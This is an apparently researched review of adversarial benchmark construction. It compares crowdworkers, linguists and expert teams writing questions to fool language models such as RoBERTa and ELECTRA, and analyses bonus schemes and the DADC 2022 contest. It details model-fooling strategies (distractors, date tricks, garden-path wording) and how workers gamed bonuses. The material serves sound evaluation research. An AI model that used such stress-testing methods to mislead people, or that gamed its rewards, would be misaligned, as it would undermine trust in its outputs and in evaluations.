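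- They offered a bonus of 5 or 10 cents for an optional challenge. One challenge was to use none of the nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in the original sentence, and another was to use only those. For a sentence about a woman who "doesn't floss while driving", one worker met the first challenge with "The woman has an automated car", which might be correct.

The third group had the same rules and bonuses, plus a chat channel where workers could ask the linguists questions and see examples of creative work.

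To compare the difficulty of the items, the team tested a version of RoBERTa that it had trained only on MultiNLI. The preprint by Parrish and colleagues gives its accuracy on all the checked items up to each round:

| Up to round | Baseline | Linguists | Linguists and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 | 85% | 81% | 85% |
| 3 | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| 4 | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| 5 | 87% | 82% | 84% |

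After five rounds, the model scored 5 points lower on the linguists' group than on the baseline. The group was already 2 points lower in the first round, before the linguists had changed anything, so their work lowered the score relative to the baseline by about 3 points. The group with the chat channel started 2 points above the baseline and ended 3 points below it, so the linguists' work there lowered the score by about 5 points.

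Much of the difference came from the baseline group, whose items got easier over the weeks. Its workers increasingly used words that hint at the label, while in the other two groups the link between words and labels kept weakening. So the linguists helped more by keeping the writing from becoming routine than by making it harder. A model that saw only the hypotheses also did worse on items from the two groups with linguists than on the baseline group's, though it still did better than chance on all three.

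Some of the added difficulty may come from unclear items. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.709 for the baseline, 0.655 for the linguists' group and 0.640 for the group with chat, and checkers confirmed 93.7%, 89.8% and 91.4% of the labels, respectively. Parrish and colleagues consider noise an unlikely explanation because they scored the model only on items with a majority label. But a majority can still agree on the label for a debatable item, and the study does not separately measure human accuracy or report results for unanimous items like those in the multiple-choice trial. The model's score fell by 5 points, but the gap between humans and the model did not necessarily widen.

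The chat channel made no measurable difference. Only about half of the workers with access used it, and the number of active users fell from 23 in the first week to 16 in the fourth, despite a bonus for taking part. In the two groups with linguists, 85% and 88% of workers found the task more enjoyable than typical tasks on the platform, compared with 68% in the baseline group, so the new rules and challenges made the task more enjoyable even without the chat.

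The linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week on analysis and new instructions, and the chat took another 8 to 10. At $40 an hour, an item cost about 38 cents in the baseline group, 50 cents with linguists and 60 cents with linguists and chat. The extra 12 cents per item for linguists is a small cost for a harder test, and the analysis would cost less per item in a larger project because linguists don't have to read every item. Individual feedback, by contrast, took the graders in the multiple-choice trial an average of half an hour per worker in each round.

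The benefits, though, appeared only for faults that the linguists had looked for. Models trained on items from the linguists' groups did better on some of the sentence templates by McCoy and colleagues, which target the same word-overlap shortcut as two of the challenges, but no better on MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI.

### The effect of a model to beat

In the experiments so far, people gave the feedback. The adversarial loop replaces them with a model, which is cheap and always available, but workers learn only whether the model got the answer wrong. In a large study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. They then trained various models on the two sets. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets,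 but worse on a varied collection of question-answering sets from elsewhere.

This result about training data also bears on tests. If adversarial questions covered reading comprehension as a whole, training on them should also help with questions from outside sets. It mainly helped with other adversarial questions, which suggests that adversarial sets share something ordinary questions lack. The simplest explanation is that a writer with a model to beat avoids everything the model does well. The resulting training data contains many traps and few of the ordinary questions that make up most outside sets. This fits Bowman's worry that adversarial test sets drift away from the task they are supposed to measure.

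*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reported a later experiment in the same format, with different results. It also assigned workers at random and collected 2,000 confirmed questions under each set of conditions. The model to beat was ELECTRA, trained on SQuAD, on the questions that had defeated three earlier models in *Beat the AI*, and on machine-written questions in a similar style. Workers with a model to beat earned a bonus for each confirmed win, but could also submit questions the model got right.

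| | No model to beat | Model to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 57 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Verified error rate | 0.63% | 1.86% |
| Time per confirmed model error | 3.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| *Score of a new model trained on the questions:* | | |
| on SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| on questions that had defeated BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| on questions that had defeated RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
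| on a collection of outside sets (MRQA) | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The model and the bonus together tripled the rate of confirmed errors and added only four seconds per question. This is the most direct evidence that the loop changes what crowdworkers write. Questions that failed to beat the model were kept in the set, so the difference must come from the writing. Many campaigns keep only the questions that beat the model, which would make the set harder than an ordinary one even if workers wrote as usual. *Beat the AI* had required every question to beat the model, and its workers took much longer. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) describes a compromise in which workers with a model to beat could submit a question, and be paid for it, after three failed attempts.

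Even so, 1.86% is a very low rate. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, a confirmed error cost about $20 of a writer's time, compared with two or three dollars in Adversarial NLI. The target was one of the best question-answering models of its day and had already trained on thousands of attacks. By 2021, crowdworkers needed a long time to defeat such a model on short Wikipedia passages.

Suggestions from a second model helped workers find errors faster. Bartolo and colleagues gave some workers a program that proposed questions, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In one version, the workers had no model to beat, but the program suggested the questions that ELECTRA had answered worst. The verified error rate rose to 4.02%, and each confirmed error took about half an hour. These workers did better than those who tried to fool ELECTRA without suggestions. Recognising and repairing a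 promising question takes less skill than thinking of one, but the resulting test is partly the work of a machine. The questions were also less useful as training data than those people had written to fool ELECTRA, with a score of 54.3 on the outside sets compared with 58.8.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In the last row of the previous table, adversarial questions improve a model's performance on outside sets, which contradicts Kaushik and colleagues. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the number of rounds mattered, since Kaushik and colleagues had collected only one. In principle, if the model learns from each round, writers have to find new weaknesses, so their items should cover more and more of the task over many rounds.

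Testing this on a full-sized task would take years, so the team made the task smaller. It chose ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever, Michael Faraday's childhood and a squirrel cage, and collected statements about them for 20 rounds. Workers only had to decide whether a statement was definitely true given the paragraph, which avoided disputes over the line between "neutral" and "contradiction". Three groups of 104 to 121 people took part. One had no model to beat, one faced the same RoBERTa throughout, and one faced a RoBERTa that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 over the 20 rounds. The team kept a statement only if three checkers agreed on its label or, when they disagreed, if four out of five did.

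Two statements from the last round show the difference. The passage says that Faraday's father married Margaret Hastwell and was the third of ten children. A worker with no model to beat wrote, "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker who faced the retrained model wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." Both are true, but checking the second requires a calculation and some knowledge of families, and the model got it wrong.

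| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements left after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Workers who faced the retrained model wrote longer and more varied statements, and their sentences became more complex from round to round, while those of the other two groups did not. The evidence on artifacts is weaker than the last row suggests. Not-true statements made up 58.5% of the set written without a model and 54.6% of the set written against the retrained model, so always guessing "not true" works better on the first set. The model that saw only the statement beat that guess by about 17 points on the first set and 15 on the second.

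### A test written by experts

Wallace and colleagues needed a test that favoured none of the three sets they were comparing as training data. Three of the authors wrote 680 statements about the ten paragraphs, and five other researchers who had published on inference or artifacts wrote 320. Both groups aimed for a wide range of reasoning and had no model to beat. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled every statement, and the team removed the 21 statements on which nine or fewer workers chose the experts' answer. The team estimated human accuracy at 93.2% using five more workers.

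Experts also make mistakes, and a check by many people doesn't catch all of them. One test item printed in the paper credits the yellow fever experiment to a Dr. Daniel Cruz and is labeled "entailment", although the paragraph calls him Daniel Ruiz. Most of the fifteen checkers must have overlooked the name or taken it for a slip.

For the first four rounds, the statements written without a model were the best training data. After that their benefit levelled off, while models trained on the adversarial statements kept improving. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% when trained on the statements written against the retrained model. It made 26% fewer errors than when trained on the statements written without a model, which implies that those gave a score of about 79%. Training on the statements written against the fixed model gave a score in between, and all three differences were statistically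 significant.

The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a newer model that had played no part in the collection. It scored 83.1% after training on the set written without a model and 85.8% after training on the set written against the retrained RoBERTa, or 16% fewer errors. Some of the original advantage was therefore specific to RoBERTa. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run because, after a while, adding more ordinary statements hardly helped.

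### Why the findings differ

The results of Kaushik and colleagues and of Wallace and colleagues look opposed because the two groups tested different things. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new statements about the same ten paragraphs used in training. By the end, a model had seen around 700 training examples for each paragraph, so the experiment measured how thoroughly the writers had covered a very small range of material. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on questions that other people had written about other texts.

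Wallace and colleagues also ran a test closer to the second kind, trying their three final models on MultiNLI and on the templates by McCoy and colleagues. All three did about as well as the model they had started from, so twenty rounds of adversarial writing had produced no general gain in inference. The early rounds also fit the less favourable study, because after four rounds a model to beat appeared to make the training data worse. The two findings can both be true if adversarial writing eventually covers a narrow subject better than ordinary writing does but does little to improve a model elsewhere.

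The better result on outside sets in *Models in the Loop* is harder to reconcile with the other findings. *Models in the Loop* collected only 2,000 questions per group and suggests that adversarial data has its biggest advantage when there is little of it, because the questions are more varied. Wallace and colleagues found the reverse and argue that small sets of varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from. Prior training may explain part of the conflict. The RoBERTa in the 20-round study had already trained on three large inference sets, so it had little to gain from a few hundred more examples of any kind, whereas the question-answering model had to learn its task from the 2,000 questions alone. The studies also differed in the task, how examples were checked and the strength of the model to beat, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

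The disagreement matters less to people who write tests than to people who train models. A test set needs clear items that the model gets wrong, whether or not training on them would improve a model. The experimental results are consistent on this point. Giving writers a model to beat raises the number of confirmed errors, expert feedback makes the clear questions harder, and linguists can keep known clues out of the items.

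It is uncertain how far these effects carry over to stronger models. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT were small by later standards, and researchers had to train each one for a single task. Even in 2021, UnifiedQA correctly answered 92.5% of the clear questions from the expert-feedback group, so a sample of 500 contained only about 20 useful failures.

None of these teams had experts write items under the same conditions as the crowdworkers. Experts graded, rewrote the rules or supplied the final test, which comes closest to a direct comparison of the two groups. The experts wrote that test without a model to beat. Before training on any statements about the ten paragraphs, ALBERT got 69.1% of the items right, 24 points below human accuracy. This gap suggests that experts can write hard items from their knowledge of the task alone, but not that they do it better than crowdworkers would.

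## Payment schemes: what writers are rewarded for

In most of these experiments, writers who faced a model could earn a bonus for beating it, so they also had more money at stake than writers who didn't. The terms of the bonus matter because writers who want it will tend to produce whatever earns it fastest, which may not be what the researchers need.

### Paying more for confident errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) arrived at the payment rule in *Beat the Machine* by trial and error. They were testing two classifiers that kept advertisements off unsuitable web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The more serious mistake was to pass hate speech as harmless, and sampling rarely finds such mistakes. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. The team therefore paid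 workers on Mechanical Turk to search for pages that fooled the classifiers. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses they submitted and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that a classifier got wrong, so nearly all their potential income came from the bonus.

At first, workers waited a few minutes to a few hours for other people to check their pages, and they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The team then showed them the classifier's label at once and paid the bonus after a trusted person confirmed the error. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about every one. The team stopped this by splitting the job in two, so that someone looking for missed hate speech could no longer earn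 money from false alarms.

The last change tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with near certainty, and proportionally less if its confidence was lower. They also got a small bonus for a page that it judged correctly but with low confidence.

For comparison, students checked a random sample of pages drawn evenly from all levels of classifier confidence. The adult-content classifier had misclassified 16% of these pages, and the hate-speech classifier 9%. Among the pages that paid workers submitted, the error rates were more than 25% and 27%, respectively. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless, while the errors in the random sample were mostly borderline cases.

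Workers paid to search for errors found more of them than sampling did, and worse ones. It is unclear whether the confidence rule contributed, because no group was offered a flat bonus. Workers could also test a page on the classifier before submitting it, so these yields may leave out many failed attempts.

Fu and colleagues used a bonus to steer writers towards particular kinds of error. They paid each worker 1 cent, plus 5 cents for every sentence that other people confirmed as a failure of their opinion classifier. A confirmed sentence earned another 5 cents if it belonged to a requested category, such as mixed feelings. The 112 workers made 555 attempts, of which 183 were confirmed failures. Only 67 of those fell into either of the two requested categories, despite the extra bonus. The payments totalled less than $14, or roughly $1.50 an hour, which may have been too little to make the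 harder task worth the effort.

### When an ambiguous question pays better

Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for a set of five questions and another 15 cents for each question that the model got wrong. Workers needed two to three minutes for a set, so the base pay came to at least $15 an hour, and a worker who fooled the model on all five questions earned double. The bonus depended only on the model's answer. Other workers later checked about 20% of the questions, and the team discarded everything from any writer who had got at least a fifth of the checked questions wrong.

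A simple calculation shows why the timing of the check matters. Suppose a writer can produce either a clear question, which fools the model 10% of the time, or an ambiguous one with two equally good answers, which fools it 40% of the time. Suppose also that each checker agrees with the writer on 95% of clear questions and on half of the ambiguous ones. With a bonus of 15 cents, the writer can expect to earn this much extra per question:

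| The team pays the bonus if the model is wrong and... | Clear question | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| (no further condition) | 1.5 cents | 6.0 cents |
| at least two of three checkers agree with the writer | 1.5 cents | 3.0 cents |
| all three checkers agree with the writer | 1.3 cents | 0.8 cents |

Without a check, five ambiguous questions bring in $1.05 on average and five clear ones about 83 cents. A majority vote, which is roughly how Adversarial NLI confirmed its items, halves the bonus from ambiguity but leaves it twice as large as the bonus from clear writing. Only the unanimous rule makes the clear question the better choice. In general, the ambiguous question pays better whenever

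chance it fools the model × chance that checkers confirm it

is higher for the ambiguous question than for the clear one.

A stronger model makes the problem worse because it answers more of the clear questions correctly but still can't reliably guess which of two good answers the writer had in mind. In this example, once the model gets less than about 6% of clear questions wrong, ambiguous ones pay better even under the unanimous rule. A team then needs more checkers, or a penalty for rejected questions as well as a bonus for confirmed ones. Discarding a careless writer's work has a limited effect. If checkers reject half of the ambiguous questions and 5% of the clear ones, a writer could make almost a third of all questions ambiguous and still expect to stay below a 20% rejection limit.

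These numbers are invented, and many writers won't be so calculating. But the workers in the study by Kaushik and colleagues adapted to what paid. The instructions told them not to ask about the structure of the passage, yet one asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the text. Checkers removed most questions of this kind. Workers paid to fool BERT also wrote fewer questions beginning with "when" (103, compared with 148 in a sample of equal size from workers without a model). BERT was probably good at dates, so asking about them didn't pay. Checkers couldn't correct this shift, because each question was fine by itself. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would limit how far they can shift towards one profitable type.

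Bartolo and colleagues paid bonuses only when a human check confirmed that the writer had fooled the model. *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game about associations between words and pictures, gave players only one chance to trick the model each time, to make the results depend less on that particular model.

### Points for beating a model

Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022), in *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, turned the whole job into a game. A player on Mechanical Turk saw a topic, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of", and wrote a yes/no question or a statement to be judged true or false. One player wrote, "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". RoBERTa answered, and the player said whether it was right. Players spent 30% of their turns checking other people's questions. Every 300 points earned them $4.40, which gives each rule a price:

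| Event | Points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | 5 | 7 cents |
| ...and the question uses the suggested topic | 4 more | 6 cents |
| ...and the question uses the suggested phrase | 4 more | 6 cents |
| The model is right | 3 | 4 cents |
| Checking another player's question | 2 | 3 cents |
| Checks lead to a different answer | −2 | −3 cents |
| Checks lead to the question being discarded | −3 | −4 cents |

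Points worked well for controlling the subject matter. In the finished set, 98% of questions used the suggested topic and 86% used the suggested phrase. Fu and colleagues' bonus for a category worked much less well, perhaps because a player can see at once whether a question contains a phrase, while other people had to judge a sentence's category.

The penalties look too small to stop cheating. A player who used both suggestions and falsely said that the model was wrong gained 13 points and lost at most 3, so they kept at least 10, compared with 3 for telling the truth. The penalty would work if the game also took back the 13 points, but Talmor and colleagues do not say whether it did.

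The team did much of the quality control after the players had written their questions. It kept 14,343 of the 144,682 questions, about one in ten. It dropped the work of anyone who did badly on a set of test questions or who had 30% or more of their own questions discarded. Of 2,537 players, 351 contributed to the finished set, and 55 of them wrote more than 85% of it. The game was therefore also a way to find a few dozen skilled and careful writers, which Talmor and colleagues count among its advantages.

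They put the average cost at 17 cents per question, about half the cost for the first CommonsenseQA. That is probably an average over all questions written, including those left out of the finished set. In an average session, a player wrote 32 questions, beat the model with 12 of them and checked 26 others. Under the rules above, the player would earn about $2.50 to $3.90 before penalties, or 8 to 12 cents per question written. If 17 cents is the full cost of writing and checking one question, each question in the finished set cost about $1.70.

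Partway through the game, researchers began showing players a chart of their own success rates, coloured red below 15% and green above 30%. Players beat the model 26.8% of the time in the ten days before the change and 35% of the time in the ten days after. The pay for a win stayed the same, so the chart itself seems to have been motivating.

The team also began to notify players each day of questions that checkers had rejected or answered differently, and introduced the 3-point penalty. Checkers' agreement with the writers then rose by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions also became easier, and the accuracy of UNICORN, a much larger model that the team used for testing, rose from 66% to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think that players had become reluctant to write anything that might be too hard for the checkers. A penalty for disagreement discourages clear questions that people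 sometimes get wrong, as well as ambiguous ones.

Both results are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the game or its players could have contributed. Still, the finished questions were hard for the models of the time. UNICORN scored 70.2% on the test questions, and GPT-3, given only a few examples, scored 52.9%, barely better than guessing. A majority vote of people was right 94.1% of the time.

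### Points for nearly fooling a person

In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) replaced the model with a human opponent. The players were Google employees, some of whom were paid for taking part. The team did not tie this pay to speed or accuracy, because it worried that doing so would distort the players' motivation.

One player, the author, reads a Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim about it and marks the sentences that show which it is. Another player, the voter, then sees two claims and must pick the false one. The voter starts with 120 points and loses one every second, and each hint uses up 30 seconds. If the voter picks correctly, the author gets the points the voter lost; otherwise, neither gets any.

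The author therefore earns the most when the voter struggles but answers correctly. A voter who needs two hints and 20 seconds keeps 40 points and gives the author 80. If voters spend 80 points on a hard but fair claim and are right nine times in ten, the author can expect 72 points. If they spend 100 points on an ambiguous claim and then guess, the author can expect only 50. An obvious claim earns almost nothing, so the rule discourages both unfair and easy claims without a separate penalty. Authors also earned points when voters liked a claim, which was meant to encourage interesting claims.

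The game produced 12,968 claims, and voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. The claims were harder to judge without evidence than those in FEVER, an earlier set that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia. FEVER contains oddities such as "Tipper Gore was created in 1048", which a reader can reject without looking anything up. A classifier given only the claim was right 79.1% of the time on FEVER and 61.9% on the new set, where guessing gives about 50%. Given the evidence as well, BERT scored 93.3% on FEVER and 78.1% on the new set.

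This can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone, because the players were different people and the game showed them which passages a search program would find for their draft. It also highlighted the matching words, so players could reword the claim to avoid those words.

The rule also did not remove every bad claim. Eisenschlos and colleagues read 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong, and found that two had the wrong label and two more lacked necessary evidence. They present another claim as a good example of reasoning, but it is debatable. It says that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin, and the game counts it as true because Milhaud married a cousin. In strict usage, a cousin's child is a first cousin once removed, so a voter had good reason to call the claim false.

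### Incentives for experienced writers

Jordan Boyd-Graber, who also worked on Fool Me Twice, argued in a keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* that skilled writers, too, need incentives to use the researchers' system, to write interesting questions that people can answer, and to make those questions hard for a machine.

The requirement that people can answer the questions is easy to overlook when the writers are experts. A crowdworker who defeats a model with a bad question has often just been careless, but an experienced question writer can do it deliberately, by choosing a fact that hardly anyone knows. Such a question still has a clear and correct answer, so checking the answer will not catch the problem. The reward has to depend on whether other people can solve the question, as it does in Fool Me Twice.

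Small bonuses are also less likely to attract people with a profession or a serious hobby, which may be why Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written largely by subject specialists, offered a prize fund. Boyd-Graber's tools relied partly on making the work less frustrating. They showed writers what a search program found for their draft, so the writers could use their own knowledge to work against it. According to Boyd-Graber, computers that beat the best human players on ordinary questions struggled with questions written this way.

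### The missing experiment on pay

None of these projects isolated the causal effect of pay on the difficulty of test items, because none varied only the bonus. No other published study appears to have done so either. Kaushik and colleagues and Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers, but only those trying to beat a model could earn the bonus.

Suggesting questions to workers can help more than offering them a bonus. When Bartolo and colleagues suggested difficult questions to workers, those workers found confirmed errors more often than workers who had a bonus and a model to beat. In CommonsenseQA 2.0, a better opponent also made a difference at the same rate of pay. As the team retrained the opponent, RoBERTa, on the players' questions, the accuracy of the larger test models on new questions fell from 74% to 66%.

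The effect of a bonus is equally hard to isolate when it is one of several measures. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers give commands to an agent in a world of blocks and report when it misunderstood them. The team offered performance incentives to make honest work more profitable than cheating. It also screened workers beforehand, blocked those who repeatedly did badly and asked workers to reflect on their own performance. The team credits the combination for the high quality of the data, so the contribution of the incentives is unknown.

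Evidence from other kinds of crowdwork suggests that a bonus may not work here. In randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others, and they had to be large enough for workers to notice. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of human–AI decision-making, therefore advises researchers to decide which behaviour they want to encourage and then test the bonus in a pilot.

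To test how payment affects adversarial writing, researchers would need to show every writer the same passages and answers from the same model, then randomly assign each writer to flat pay, a bonus for fooling the model, or a bonus only for confirmed errors. The flat rate would have to match the average earnings of the other groups, since otherwise a difference could come from how much writers were paid rather than what they were paid for.

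## Expert attempts: specialists writing against a model

In May 2022, a contest gave trained people the job that crowdworkers had done in the earlier campaigns. The organisers of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection asked each team to write 100 extractive questions against a single model on Dynabench. The DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) gives the rules:

- Before the contest, teams could practise against the same model as often as they liked.
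- For the contest itself they got new passages, and they could not try out drafts on a passage they meant to use.
- The first 100 questions counted, and teams could not withdraw any.
- An expert then checked that each question had only one valid answer in the passage and needed no specialist knowledge.
- The team with the highest verified error rate won.

A team from the University of Texas at Austin was in first place when it described its work in *longhorns at DADC 2022*. The model had got 62% of the team's questions wrong, but this is a raw error rate because the expert check was not finished. The ranking is still provisional in the published proceedings of *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*. The programme of the DADC Workshop (2022) lists talks by three teams, Fireworks, Longhorns and Supersamplers, but no scores. A final ranking does not seem to have been published,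 and detailed results are available for only one other team.

### How the Texas team chose its questions

The team consisted of professors, postdocs and students from linguistics, computer science and two neighbouring departments. They began with a list of about 30 things that might confuse a model, from negation and ambiguous pronouns to arithmetic. They divided the list among themselves and tried each idea on a small sample of passages, recording how often it fooled the model and how many passages it could be used on. Only a few ideas fooled the model more than half the time, and those did not work on every passage.

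The team also asked the model nonsensical questions to find out how it chose its answers. Given a passage about Stephen Austin, who colonised Texas in the nineteenth century, and asked who won the Golden Globe for Best Actor in 1997, the model answered "Stephen Austin". It had evidently learnt to look for an answer of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question. In a short passage with only one name, this works however complicated the question is. It is much less reliable in a passage that names ten people, so the team looked for passages like that and skipped unpromising ones.

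For the 100 official questions, the team used only the strategies that had worked best in the trials, often two at once:

| Strategy | Example | The team's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | The wording resembles what the passage says about narrow belts around stars, but the sizes fit only the wide ones | Very successful and often usable |
| Time | Asks where the Opry, a country-music show, was on a date between two of its moves | Very successful, but few passages have enough dates |
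| Garden path | The last word of the question changes whom it is about | Usable on many passages, but the model often coped |
| Pronouns | The answer is "the founders", whom the passage refers to only as "their" at the key point | Few suitable passages |
| Lists | Asks for all nine composers in a list, of whom the model names three | Few suitable passages |

In the second example, the show moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle in 1936. The team asked about June 13, 1935, when the show was still at the Hillsboro. The model matched "June 13" to the same words in the passage and named the Tabernacle.

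Little of this requires a degree in linguistics. The crowdworkers who wrote Adversarial NLI also relied heavily on dates and numbers, and anyone can see that a passage full of names offers more wrong answers. Garden-path questions, the strategy that draws most on linguistics, were among the less reliable. The researchers' main advantage was probably their method. They tested each idea before using any of their 100 questions, worked out why some ideas failed, and then matched the strategy to the passage. A crowdworker paid by the question has little reason to spend hours on unpaid experiments.

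The team concedes that its questions are unlike ordinary ones, because people usually ask about the main point of a text and avoid confusing grammar, but it still considers them fair. A person reading the passage on the Opry would hardly ask where the show was on a particular day, but someone might well ask a digital assistant. That defence works for the questions about dates and lists, but less well for garden-path questions, which people rarely ask on purpose.

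### A second team and a fault in the scoring

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described the same contest from a smaller team's point of view. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. The website credited them with 47 wins out of 100. They judged two of these to be their own mistakes, but also found ten questions on which the website had scored a wrong model answer as right. The model's raw error rate on their questions was therefore 47% by the website's count, 45% without the two mistakes, and 55% once the ten missed wins are added. If 55% is the fair figure, the difference from the Texas team's 62% could easily be chance, with only 100 questions from each team.

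The ten disputed questions exposed a weakness in the rule that compares answers by their overlap in words. In one passage, the producer Eric Fellner said that a fellow producer, Tim Bevan, was developing a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The team asked what Fellner was working on and wanted the answer "a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*", but the model gave only the title of the original film. The question, at least as the team later paraphrased it, is imprecise, since the passage credits the sequel to Bevan. The overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Ignoring "a", the score here is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 80%, which is double the 40% needed for a match, even though the model named the wrong film.

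Damian Romero reported this case and a similar one in the discussion thread *Task 1 false positives* (2022). Max Bartolo, one of the organisers, agreed that both looked like valid wins and asked the team to mark any others for the expert who would check the questions. The same rule applied in the crowdsourcing campaigns on Dynabench, where workers paid by the question had less reason to report such cases. Some of those campaigns may therefore have missed model errors of this kind.

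The team then exploited the model's tendency to give short answers. They asked for the "full location" of a television plot and marked "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean" as the answer. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean". It is debatable whether this is an error, because the contest rules required writers to mark the shortest phrase that correctly answers the question, and the model's answer is vague but not false. It scores 60% by the overlap formula, so the website would have counted it as a match. The scoring rule may be about right here, though it is too lenient about "sequel to", and no single threshold handles both cases well.

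The three linguists called the model "extremely difficult" to fool and worried that many of the questions that did fool it were too unnatural to be useful. One of these questions begins, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". The linguists recommended asking writers to rate how natural each question sounds, so that a team can see when its writers are fooling the model only with contorted sentences.

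### Comparing the experts with crowdworkers

The closest crowdworker results come from two studies of similar models. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), crowdworkers wrote questions against several versions of RoBERTa. The verified error rate was 21.4% for a version trained only on SQuAD and 6.7% for a version also trained on the questions in *Beat the AI* and on machine-written ones.

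Romero Diaz and colleagues cite this study for the contest model, but the organisers used the best question-answering model available on Dynabench. A few months earlier, that had been the ELECTRA model from *Models in the Loop*, which was trained similarly to the second RoBERTa but was harder to fool. Crowdworkers had fooled it with only 1.86% of their questions. The contest model was probably this ELECTRA, but the published accounts do not confirm this.

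Whichever it was, the experts' rates of 45% to 62% are many times higher. Some of the difference comes from how the Texas team worked. It skipped passages, could practise on the model beforehand, and had up to ten people discuss a question before submitting it. The team's figure is also unverified.

Skipping passages can't explain much of the difference. Even if the team would have failed on every passage it skipped, and each passage would have produced one question, it would have had to skip more than 800 passages while writing its 100 questions to bring its error rate down from 62% to 6.7%. The team says it skipped passages "occasionally". The expert check is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to reject almost nine in ten of the claimed wins. Practice, teamwork, skill and time could each account for a large part of the remaining difference.

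The crowdworkers in the RoBERTa study spent less than two minutes on each question, while the Texas team needed 5 to 10 minutes per passage. A comparison of working time per model error is therefore fairer than a comparison of error rates. For the Texas team, this has to be estimated:

person-minutes per error = minutes per passage × people present ÷ (questions per passage × error rate)

With one person present and one question per passage, this gives 8 to 16 minutes (5 ÷ 0.62 and 10 ÷ 0.62). With four people it gives 32 to 65 minutes, and with ten, 81 to 161. The true figure is lower if the team often wrote several questions on one passage, and higher if it includes the pilot trials, the skipped passages and any questions the expert later rejected.

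Romero Diaz and colleagues timed their own work. They wrote about half of their questions alone and the rest together on calls, so their results also give some idea of what teamwork adds.

| Writers | Model | Error rate | Person-minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | RoBERTa, SQuAD only | 21.4% (verified) | 8 |
| Crowdworkers | RoBERTa, with adversarial training | 6.7% (verified) | 28 |
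| Crowdworkers | ELECTRA, with adversarial training | 1.9% (verified) | 81 |
| Crowdworkers with suggested questions and answers | The same ELECTRA | 9.5% (verified) | 11 |
| Romero Diaz and colleagues, alone | Contest model | 43% (raw) | 26 |
| The same team, in pairs | Contest model | 51% (raw) | 46 |
| The same team, all three together | Contest model | 36% (raw) | 74 |
| Texas team | Contest model | 62% (raw) | 8–16 for each person present |

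The table's times for the two RoBERTa models are the average time per question divided by the error rate. The linguists fooled the model far more often than crowdworkers did but spent far longer on each question. If the contest model was as hard to fool as the RoBERTa with adversarial training, a linguist working alone took about as long per error as a crowdworker. If it was the ELECTRA, linguists found errors about three times as fast as crowdworkers.

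The cost also depends on wages. At $15 an hour for crowdworkers and the $40 an hour that Parrish and colleagues assumed for linguists, an error cost about $7 from crowdworkers against the stronger RoBERTa and $20 against ELECTRA, compared with about $17 from a linguist working alone and $31 from a pair. For the Texas team, the estimate is $5 to $11 with one person present and $21 to $43 with four. A high error rate is therefore a poor guide to cost, though these figures do not establish whether experts are cheaper or more expensive than crowdworkers.

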